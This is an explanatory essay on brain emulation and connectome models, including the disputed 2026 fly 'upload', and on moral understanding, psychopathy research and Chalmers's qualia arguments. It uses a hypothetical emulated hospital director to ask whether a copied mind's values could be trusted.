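# Moral understanding in emulated and brain-based minds, and what it means for trusting machine values

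## Brain emulation, brain-based computing and the question of trust

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes, not only its behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. An emulation of a particular person's or animal's brain is called an upload. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and a company's claim in 2026 to have uploaded a fly proved unjustified when examined. A technical roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008 gave the field its present shape. The field remains tiny, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

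The usual reasons for wanting emulations are scientific and medical. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention the hope that artificial intelligence (AI) with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align, that is, to give aims that match what people want or value. Max Schons, who led the work on their report, gives this hope as his original motive in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, but adds that the speed of AI development has since made him less sure of it.

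Suppose a woman has run a large hospital for twenty years. Her colleagues know her as kind and sensible, she owns up to her mistakes, and nobody can remember her bending a rule for a friend. She is dying, and she agrees to let researchers scan her brain. Later, they run a program that talks as she did and asks after her deputies' children. A minister has already refused to let an AI system share out scarce medicines across the country without asking anyone, even though it plans deliveries better than any human. The minister must now decide whether to give the copy that authority.

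The argument for trusting an emulation of a trustworthy person is that people had good reason to trust her, and the emulation is her. Whether this argument holds depends first on whether the program is a copy of her brain or only a very good imitation of her, and then on which of the things that made her trustworthy were preserved in the scan.

The system that the minister turned down is probably a language model, a program trained first to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and then to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. It learned from millions of people but doesn't copy any one of them. Brain-based computing is a looser category that falls between language models and uploads. Its machines use living neurons (such as lab-grown clumps of brain tissue), borrow the brain's design, or learn from recordings of brain activity, without copying any one person. Such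 a machine might share the hospital director's circuit plan but have none of her past experience.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues adopt, matters most here. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside it. An emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps as the brain, at the chosen level of detail, so it behaves like the brain for the same reasons.

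One example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions, on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so very many different brains could have produced the same pages.

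A language model trained on the twenty years of letters, minutes and recorded meetings that the hospital director left behind might fool her deputies for weeks. The minister would still have little reason to expect it to decide as she would in an epidemic unlike anything in those records, which is when the decision would matter most.

People in the field use these words loosely. Schons told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, in May 2026 that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. In his essay he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. He makes the same factual point both times, so the difference in wording matters little. Under the 2008 definition, a model fitted to one person's output is a simulation of that person. A general-purpose chatbot is hardly a model of any brain, because it isn't fitted to any particular person.

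Emulating a brain "at a chosen level of detail" requires deciding which details to copy. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares this with emulating a game console. A laptop program that emulates the Nintendo 64 recreates the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so the old games run as they always did. A weather simulation, by contrast, uses approximations coarser than the real atmosphere and goes wrong if it runs too far ahead. Engineers designed the console and know which of its details a game depends on, but nobody knows this for a brain. It could be enough to copy neurons and their connections, or a faithful copy might also need hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or the states of single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as a strictly empirical question, which modellers will have to settle by building models and seeing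 where they fail.

### Recording, mapping, running

An emulation would need recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a running model built from both.

Emulation researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Ordinary hospital scanners cover a whole human brain but cannot pick out single neurons, so they record from inside the skull. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal, in hundreds or a few thousand cells. Microscopes can follow fluorescent markers in about a million mouse neurons, but too slowly to separate the spikes of many of them. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and observe the effects, which lets them identify causes and not just correlations. They need such data first to set the model's parameters and later to test it. According to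 Zanichelli and colleagues, no team had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved. The closest recordings, made at lower speeds, covered about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm.

Researchers map a brain after death, and the process destroys it. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The images show little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires.

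To run the model, programmers give each neuron an equation. In the simplest common version, "leaky integrate-and-fire", a neuron adds up its inputs while some of the charge leaks away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. More detailed versions track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. The programmers test the model by comparing its activity with recordings not used to build it, or by connecting it to a virtual body and comparing its behaviour with the animal's.

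Mapping is getting cheaper much faster than recording is getting more complete, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to last because physical limits make it hard to record every neuron in a mammal. They plan to learn from small animals how structure translates into function, then apply those rules to bigger brains. An upload of the hospital director made this way would have her wiring, but how its neurons responded to one another would be largely inferred from other brains, many of them not human. That may turn out to be harmless, but it casts some doubt on the minister's reason for trusting the copy, which was that it is her.

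### What a minimal emulation would need

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales that run from pure simulation towards emulation, and one row of their table is labelled "minimal brain emulation". Its requirements are demanding despite the name, as a comparison with the best-known whole-brain model so far shows. Philip Shiu and colleagues published that model, of the adult fruit fly, in 2024.

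Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how simple that model is. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is c × A_ij. Here A_ij is the number of synapses (contact points) from j to i, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory, and c is a single number for the entire brain, which the modellers found by trial and error.

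| | Minimal brain emulation | Fly brain model of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, with verified synapses | Complete map; strengths inferred from synapse counts |
| Extent | Roughly the whole body | Brain only, about 140,000 neurons |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Excitatory or inhibitory, otherwise identical |
| Plasticity | Full, with connections growing and disappearing | Largely missing |
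| Detail within a neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems with feedback | Largely missing |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Single spikes |

Plasticity is the change in connections by which a brain learns. Neuromodulation is the effect of chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine on how whole circuits respond, so that a hungry fly and a full one treat the same drop of sugar differently. A copy of the hospital director without plasticity could not form lasting memories after the scan, and one without neuromodulation might well differ from her in temperament.

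Schons's own list in Asimov Press is shorter (wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate activity, plasticity), and he grants that no existing model has all of it. A model could also meet the criteria and still be a poor emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches its original, as a separate quantity to measure, and they use their table only to decide whether a model is a candidate.

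The fly model does surprisingly well given how much it leaves out. When its sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads through the network to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The model also predicts which neurons along the way should matter, and experimenters tested these predictions on living flies with optogenetics. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that some predictions held and some failed. A map of connections therefore seems partly sufficient to run a fly's feeding reflex.

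### The fly that Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded

On 7 March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, beside a flickering picture of a brain. Its chief executive then announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the claim, but probably far fewer read the technical account that followed on 10 March.

That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains how the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body. When the body touches virtual sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a handful of the fly's thousand-plus neurons that carry commands down to the body, and turns that activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom".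 Controllers that had already learned to imitate a fly's movements carry out these instructions, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. The team openly acknowledges that it chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, that the visual activity is "somewhat decorative", and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely absent.

So the brain model chooses from a few commands and the body does the walking. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps, and Eon's model has none of them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the connectome (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk), and this objection is hard to answer. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has replied that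 uploading comes in levels. If so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is every model that uses anatomical wiring data, which makes the word too broad to be useful.

Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington responded by connecting a virtual fly body to the connectome of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They trained an artificial network between the two by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and the hybrid walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might walk too. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of the five authors of the 2025 report, agrees in the same article that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

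The worm experiment also has weaknesses. The reviewers whose comments appear with *The digital sphinx* point out that Brunton's team claimed a randomly wired network would do as well, but didn't test this. A worm's circuits also produce rhythmic movement, which may have helped with a rhythmic task like walking. And since Eon had released no paper or code, the team had to reconstruct the work it was criticizing. The reviewers still mostly accept the main lesson, that matching outputs do not show matching internal workings. One of them asks whether the team could have discovered from the results that it was using the wrong brain if it hadn't known from the start.

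The minister is in much the same position, with a program that behaves like the hospital director and no independent way to see why. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* suggests what to check. The foundation works on brain emulation itself, so its criticism comes from inside the field. It wants modellers to check whether a copy's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the living animal's, both during a task and outside one, and whether the copy holds the memories or connection strengths of one individual. A model that fails these tests is a generic fly. For a person the last test matters most, because the medicines would be entrusted to a copy of one particular person.

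Some of the missing data has since been published. In June 2026 *Nature* published a fly connectome that joins brain and nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a nervous system of local circuits that work together, with less central control than biologists had assumed, so leaving out the nerve cord now looks like a more serious omission. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, presents the male counterpart. At over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). That paper also reports a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of a single zebrafish larva.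 For uploading, this may matter more than size, because it ties a map to the individual it came from.

Within days, hobbyists were using the male fly's connectome to play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. The simulated fly in the virtual-reality game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and made little use of visual input, and in other projects the learning happened in software around the connectome. He thinks running an intact connectome all the way from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

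He also notes that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning plays a far larger part in the mammalian cortex. A map of one fly's brain therefore describes much of any other fly's brain. The hospital director presumably learned most of what set her apart from other people, and that learning would be stored in the very connection strengths that today's models set to a constant.

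### Human brains

The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues put this at 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. (A table in the same report has 0.000001 per cent, which looks like an error, since a human brain has a volume of somewhat more than a million cubic millimetres.) Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in the sample and had fully proofread 104 of them.

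Simulating a network the size of a human brain is easier than mapping a brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which works out to about ten hours. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and cut the connections to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run showed that the hardware can handle a model of this size, but the model does not reproduce the mind of the person scanned.

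The same goes for most things called a "digital twin" of a brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on personal models of 6,986 people, which researchers adjusted until the simulated scanner signals resembled each person's own. In the groups where they checked, the personal models fitted recorded activity 12 per cent better on average than group models did. Each twin consists of 90 regions, and different processes inside those regions could give the same signal, so brain scans raise the same problem as the diary. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a more ambitious twin, which they plan to train on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether it is feasible and what it would be useful for.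 Even people working towards a true human emulation think it is probably decades off.

Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness, the preservation of personality and ethics from their report. One of their tables does list "personality-defining characteristics" as something on which a model's output could be graded, from no traits to a complete profile, but the row for a minimal brain emulation has no such entry. A program could meet every requirement in that row, and the minister would still not know whether it had kept the director's patience or whether it was conscious at all.

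## Moral knowledge, moral understanding and concern for others

Someone who hopes that a copy of the hospital director would inherit "human morality" could mean four different things. Suppose the minister tests the copy by having it allocate 400 courses of a scarce antibiotic. It sends most of them to a poor northern district, where the patients are sickest, rather than to the richer hospital that asked first. Most people would call this the right decision.

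That much is moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable answers or actions for any reason, even a poor one. Perhaps the program sends supplies to whichever district is farthest from the capital, and the sickest patients happened to live there. Moral competence means producing the right answers because of the considerations that make them right, which here are how ill people are and how much the drug would help them. Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to judge new cases. Moral concern means being moved to act by the interests of others, so that the program would send the drug north for the sake of the people who need it.

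| | What would show it | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A long record of acceptable decisions | Luck, or a run of easy cases |
| Competence | Decisions that change when a relevant fact changes and stay put when an irrelevant one does | A rule of thumb that usually agrees with the relevant facts, such as distance from the capital |
| Understanding | Sound judgements and explanations in unfamiliar cases | Remembered explanations, or a good adviser |
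| Concern | Helping at some cost when nobody is watching | Fear of punishment, or a wish for approval |

The minister can easily expose the distance rule by rerunning the case with the sickest patients close to the capital. Researchers test language models in a similar way. There is no equally simple test for concern, because anyone who wants people to think he cares has good reason to act like a caring person whenever they might find out if he didn't.

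People can also have some of the four without the others. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because Jim is his friend, though he believes this is wicked. He has concern, and arguably competence, but he couldn't explain why he is right. A professor of ethics might give an excellent lecture on why people should visit the sick without ever doing so herself.

### Why good advice does not give understanding

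Most people will take a stranger's word for the time of the next train, but many find it odd to take someone's word for whether abortion is wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys explanations of what might be wrong with trusting other people on moral questions. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or testimony can't pass it on, or the habit of relying on it is bad for one's character. The explanation most closely associated with Hills is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it, and that testimony doesn't supply it.

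Plagiarism is a common example. A new student asks a teacher she has good reason to trust whether plagiarism is wrong. The teacher says it is, because it is a form of stealing. If moral knowledge exists and people can pass it on, the student now knows that plagiarism is wrong and why.

In a 2009 article, Hills listed six abilities that understanding requires. Someone who understands why plagiarism is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and can explain it in her own words. She can conclude that it is wrong from the reason (it is stealing), and can give the right reason when told that it is wrong. She can also do both in similar but not identical cases.

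The student can manage the original case mostly by repeating what the teacher said. Then her roommate buys an essay from a willing ghostwriter, so nothing has been stolen. If the student has only the teacher's sentence, she must either conclude that her roommate did nothing wrong or go back and ask. If she understood the matter, she would see that the teacher's reason doesn't apply here but another does, since the roommate is deceiving whoever marks the essay. The teacher could add a sentence about ghostwriters, but it wouldn't cover someone who hands in the same essay for two courses. Each time the teacher tells her something, the student gains a belief but not the ability to judge the next case without being told.

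Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes a passage in which Hills contrasts a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", with someone who merely has access to one. A student who could telephone the teacher at any hour has only this kind of access, but would still give excellent answers for years.

*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, grants that testimony yields at best knowledge and that understanding is worth having, but denies that anyone would therefore do better to disregard reliable advice. This seems right, and it applies to the case of the medicines. If the program did what a panel of wise doctors told it, the patients would have little to complain about. They would be in trouble only when the panel was out of reach or had never met such a case, but a minister who wants a system that acts without asking anyone is planning for those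 situations.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities to explain and infer is too narrow. Among other things, she thinks this list cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A doctor who has spent a frightened night on a hospital trolley may come to understand something about leaving patients to wait, even if she could already have recited all the reasons against it.

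The disagreement affects what an examiner should look for. On Hills's account, a fluent and correct explanation is part of the evidence for moral understanding, but on Sliwa's, a nurse who always knows what she owes her patients may understand perfectly well even if she can never say how she knows it. Fluency is the easiest part for a program built on human writing to imitate. On both accounts, it is important to see how the candidate handles cases that nobody has prepared it for.

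### Judging an act wrong and not minding

Philosophers disagree about whether someone could understand why an act is wrong and have no motivation at all to avoid it. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). The motive may be weak, and greed or fear may outweigh it. Externalists hold that the judgement and the motive are separate, though they usually occur together. Their standard example is the amoralist, an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements "while remaining utterly indifferent" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Motivation*).

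The case for internalism starts from how closely motives follow judgements. If an argument convinces a voter that she ought to support the other party, she will usually feel some inclination to vote for it without any further incentive. Externalists explain this by a standing wish to do whatever is right, which most people have and the amoralist lacks. Michael Smith, who defends a form of internalism, replies that good people care directly about their children's well-being and the fair treatment of their friends, and that caring about these things only because they are right would be a kind of fetishism. Externalists can answer that a decent person may care about them both directly and because they are right.

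Internalists usually explain the amoralist by denying that he means what he says. On their account, when he calls theft "wrong" he uses the word in inverted commas, to report what other people call wrong. Some people surely do talk like this. But if internalists say this about every apparent amoralist, with no independent way to check it, no possible evidence could count against their theory.

Other internalists weaken the thesis and hold only that moral judgments must motivate people who are thinking and willing normally. This allows for depression, which externalists also cite as a counterexample. A depressed man may sincerely judge that he ought to ring his sister and be unable to care whether he does. Psychopaths are harder to exclude this way, because many of them seem neither depressed nor confused.

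The minister doesn't need to settle the dispute between internalists and externalists. Both accept that a person can state correct moral verdicts for years without being moved by them, but they disagree about whether those verdicts count as moral judgements. Even if internalism were true, it wouldn't guarantee concern for others, since someone may be strongly motivated to do what he judges right but care mainly about staying blameless.

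### Psychopaths and moral dilemmas

Psychopathy is the nearest thing to a natural test of these distinctions. It is a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually measure it in offenders with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 0-to-40 scale based on interviews and records.

The best-known study, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010), has its conclusion in its title. It compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. The men read 21 dilemmas and answered yes or no to the question "Would you do it?" Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a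 footbridge to stop the trolley.

All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. Nor did they differ significantly on a questionnaire with simpler items, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. In a stress test, however, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in both other groups but did not rise significantly in the psychopathic men. Cima and colleagues inferred that people can judge such dilemmas without normal emotional reactions, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but are indifferent to it.

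The study is too weak to support its strong title. Comparing 14 people with 35 is likely to detect a difference only if it is large, nearly a full standard deviation. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men were more willing to accept it, by 20 to 40 percentage points, but with so few men this was not statistically significant. The reported psychopathy scores are also inconsistent. The researchers counted a man as psychopathic if he scored 26 or more, yet they give the group an average of 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6. No set of scores between 26 and 40 can have that average and that standard deviation. Either the table contains a mistake or some of the 14 did not meet the cut-off.

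The wording of the question also matters. "Would you do it?" is a question about choice, and a person can choose to do what he considers wrong. Tassy and colleagues asked 102 French students both what they would do and what they found acceptable (*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 2013). Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in their choices but not in their judgments. This supports the first half of the Dutch study's title better than the Dutch study itself does, though only for students.

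The experiment did not measure whether the men cared. The researchers inferred that they "don't care" from their diagnosis and behaviour, but the 23 comparison offenders had also committed murders and sexual offences.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

Researchers have also tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. They describe a transgression and ask whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. According to Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting would not. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small group of psychopathic offenders, who tended to insist that all the transgressions were wrong, whatever anybody in authority said.

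Many people took this as a sign that psychopaths don't grasp what is special about moral rules. But the result fits that interpretation poorly, because someone who thought all rules were like a dress code should have said that an authority could waive them all. Blair's own explanation was that the prisoners wanted to look thoroughly reformed, in the hope of early release.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012). They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so nobody could look good by condemning them all. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but his IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The team concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths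 cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do know.

Levy thinks even the cautious version gives the prisoners too much credit. Blair had asked whether an act was wrong. In Levy's reading, Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked which acts most people would call wrong, which an anthropologist can answer about a culture whose morality she rejects. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each category made the task even easier. Levy points out that intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the prisoners were working out a pattern in other people's language. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional component of psychopathy (shallow feelings, lack of remorse) did worse.

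On this interpretation the prisoners were like the student who relies on her teacher, except that the student believes what the teacher told her. Levy suggests that psychopaths may know the rules without believing that an act's causing distress is a reason not to do it. He offers this partly as a prediction that they will deny that some moral rules bind them if they are asked the right questions and have no reason to pretend. If he is right, new cases are a less reliable test of understanding than they seemed, because a clever observer can extend a pattern to new cases without understanding the reason for it. Others doubt that anyone could understand that reason without being able to suffer.

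### What the pooled evidence shows

When Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research, studies that asked psychopaths directly whether acts were right or wrong, or people good or bad, had shown no consistent deficit. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants, some of them offenders and many students or members of the public. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. This accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people in moral judgement.

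The true effect could be even smaller, since the published studies averaged 0.18 and the unpublished ones 0.03, although that difference fell just short of significance. Total psychopathy scores could also mask opposite effects, which cancel out when the components are combined. A later study, *Rational, emotional, or both*, reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions in dilemmas. One unpublished study in the meta-analysis, with only 29 violent offenders, even found that the more callous men appealed to high moral principles more often than the others.

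Marshall and colleagues also had to decide what counts as unusual. As is customary in this research, they scored a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as evidence of a moral deficit. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would score it the other way.

Later work partly resolves this ambiguity. Someone may agree to push the man off the footbridge because five lives outweigh one, or because killing doesn't bother him much. The "CNI model" separates these possibilities by varying each dilemma, so that in some versions the harm brings little benefit and in others a moral rule demands action instead of forbidding it. Someone who is counting lives will change his answer when the numbers change. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, reports that psychopathic traits are reliably associated with less sensitivity to moral rules. In several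 samples they were also associated with less sensitivity to consequences, though other samples did not show this. When people with these traits choose to sacrifice one person, their choice is therefore not a sign of special concern for the other five.

Differences also appear when researchers ask about something closer to concern for others. In a smaller analysis of six studies, Marshall and colleagues looked at questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether anyone gets hurt, with a correlation of −0.26. They also gave somewhat less weight to most other considerations, so this may not be specific to harm. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and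 Physical Harm*, they examined fear and physical harm separately in 40 people from the community and found that psychopathy affected judgements about frightening others. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* describes a brain-scanning study in which one group rated how guilty they would feel about everyday wrongs and a second group, of 32 people, rated how wrong the acts were. The second group's ratings had no significant association with psychopathic traits.

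These studies are small, and every study in the main meta-analysis used hypothetical cases, so participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. The studies don't settle whether psychopaths understand morality in Hills's sense. But a lack of empathy and guilt is part of the definition of psychopathy, and questions about right and wrong barely detect that lack.

The correlation of 0.14 suggests that such questions would work badly as a screening test. Suppose the minister rejected the half of candidates with the most unusual verdicts. If both traits follow a bell curve, this would catch about 54 or 55 of every 100 candidates in the more psychopathic half of the population, compared with 50 if the minister tossed a coin.

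Psychopaths have human brains, so a perfect emulation of a psychopath would meet every requirement for a copy of a human mind, and it might well give unremarkable answers to the minister's questions. The program's origin in a human brain is therefore weak evidence that it cares what happens to the patients in the north. The director's record is better evidence, because she admitted mistakes when it would have been easier not to, but it only covers what she did before the scan. If the scan lost her concern but kept her knowledge of what people call right, the program could still pass an examination in medical ethics. The minister would have to see what it does with the antibiotics when it would lose something by making the decent choice and has no reason to think anyone will check.

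## The argument that copying a brain copies its morality

The minister's advisers might reply that a good enough copy couldn't lose the director's concern for her patients and keep the rest of her. They could set out their argument like this:

1. The causal organisation of a person's brain fixes her moral dispositions.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces that organisation.
3. So a faithful emulation has the same moral dispositions as the person.
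4. How far people should trust someone depends on her dispositions.

If so, anyone who had good reason to trust the director has equally good reason to trust a faithful emulation of her.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if something happens, even if it never does. The director was disposed to own up to her mistakes, so she would have owned up to others if she had made them. The philosopher David Chalmers defines causal organisation precisely in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). To specify it, one lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the parts. What the parts are made of is not included. The same brain has a coarse organisation (two hemispheres that affect each other) and much finer ones. Chalmers means a level fine enough to determine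 how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably enough.

On this definition, it is hard to deny that the organisation of the director's brain fixes her behaviour. If a description of her neurons left open whether she would admit a mistake, it would be too coarse, and the modeller would have to look inside the neurons. Some causes of her behaviour are outside the brain. Mandelbaum (2022) points out in *Everything and More* that hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs affect how aggressive people are, but a modeller can add those organs to the list of parts.

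The premise that an emulation can reproduce the organisation is harder to defend, because the definition sets no limit on how fine the necessary level of detail might be. Kent (2019) notes in *Replication Ethics* that brain emulation relies on a finite set of relevant features and processes accounting for all human behaviour. Such a set may exist, but nobody has identified it. The argument concerns only faithful emulations, and whether real ones would be faithful is an empirical question.

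The premise about trust doesn't require an emulation to be the same person as the original. Kent points out that even a conscious emulation need not be. He compares this with fatherhood, where the discovery of DNA supplied a further fact that many people now care about, and says that science might yet find a similar fact about personal identity. The minister doesn't have to wait for that, because a program with all of the director's dispositions would send the antibiotics to the same districts even if it were not her. Identity would matter more to her husband, or to a court deciding whether contracts she signed bind the program. The minister does have to remember that behaviour depends on circumstances as well as dispositions, and a program's circumstances would be very unlike a hospital director's.

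The argument is also ambiguous about whether moral dispositions include dispositions to feel as well as to behave. Many people want someone they trust to care about them as well as behave predictably. If caring involves feeling something, then the director's moral dispositions include dispositions to feel, and it is much less obvious that causal organisation fixes those than that it fixes her behaviour.

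### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers argues that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained organisation, in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance and defends it by arguing that denying it leads to absurd results.

Suppose a silicon duplicate of the director's brain would behave as she does but feel nothing. Surgeons could, in principle, turn her into this duplicate gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals. Then they replace its neighbour, let the two chips communicate digitally, and carry on until no neurons are left. Each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so her brain's organisation never changes, and at every stage she behaves as she would have without the operation.

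She starts with rich experiences and, by assumption, ends with none. They might vanish all at once, when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. The surgeons could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers rejects this because the known laws of nature contain no such abrupt breaks, and because any breaking point (a quarter of the neurons, or half) would be arbitrary.

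The other possibility is that her experiences fade. Chalmers imagines a man, Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe sees dull pink instead of bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of the crowd's roar, and feels a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But he still talks about the bright red shirts and may even complain about the noise. If judging is a matter of how the brain functions, he sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid. Likewise, the director would say at the halfway stage that a frightened patient's cries distress her, and believe it, while feeling almost nothing.

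Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because in all familiar cases people who think clearly can judge their own experiences reasonably well. He concludes that the experiences would not fade and that the silicon duplicate is therefore conscious. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

So far the argument shows only that the duplicate has experiences, which might be quite unlike the director's. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment. Suppose the duplicate sees blue where she sees red. If the surgeons replace her brain a tenth at a time, the experience must differ noticeably between two neighbouring stages, since ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. They build a silicon version of the tenth replaced between those stages, install it beside the original tissue and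 add a switch. As they flip the switch, her experience of the apple on her desk changes from red to blue and back, but she notices nothing because her brain's organisation has stayed the same.

Chalmers thinks this is even less believable than Joe's case. But in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) does not find it at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change of this kind, and van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that the switching argument equivocates. Chalmers has since come to think the fading argument is stronger.

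The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome for the operation. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the patient realizes she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. She is right about her experience but unable to report it. Chalmers replies that no part of her brain could account for her panic. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she was calm, and presumably Searle doesn't think the chips are panicking. This reply seems right, because if the patient could be horrified while every part of her brain worked exactly as before, her thoughts would be independent of what her brain was doing.

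### A reply from vagueness

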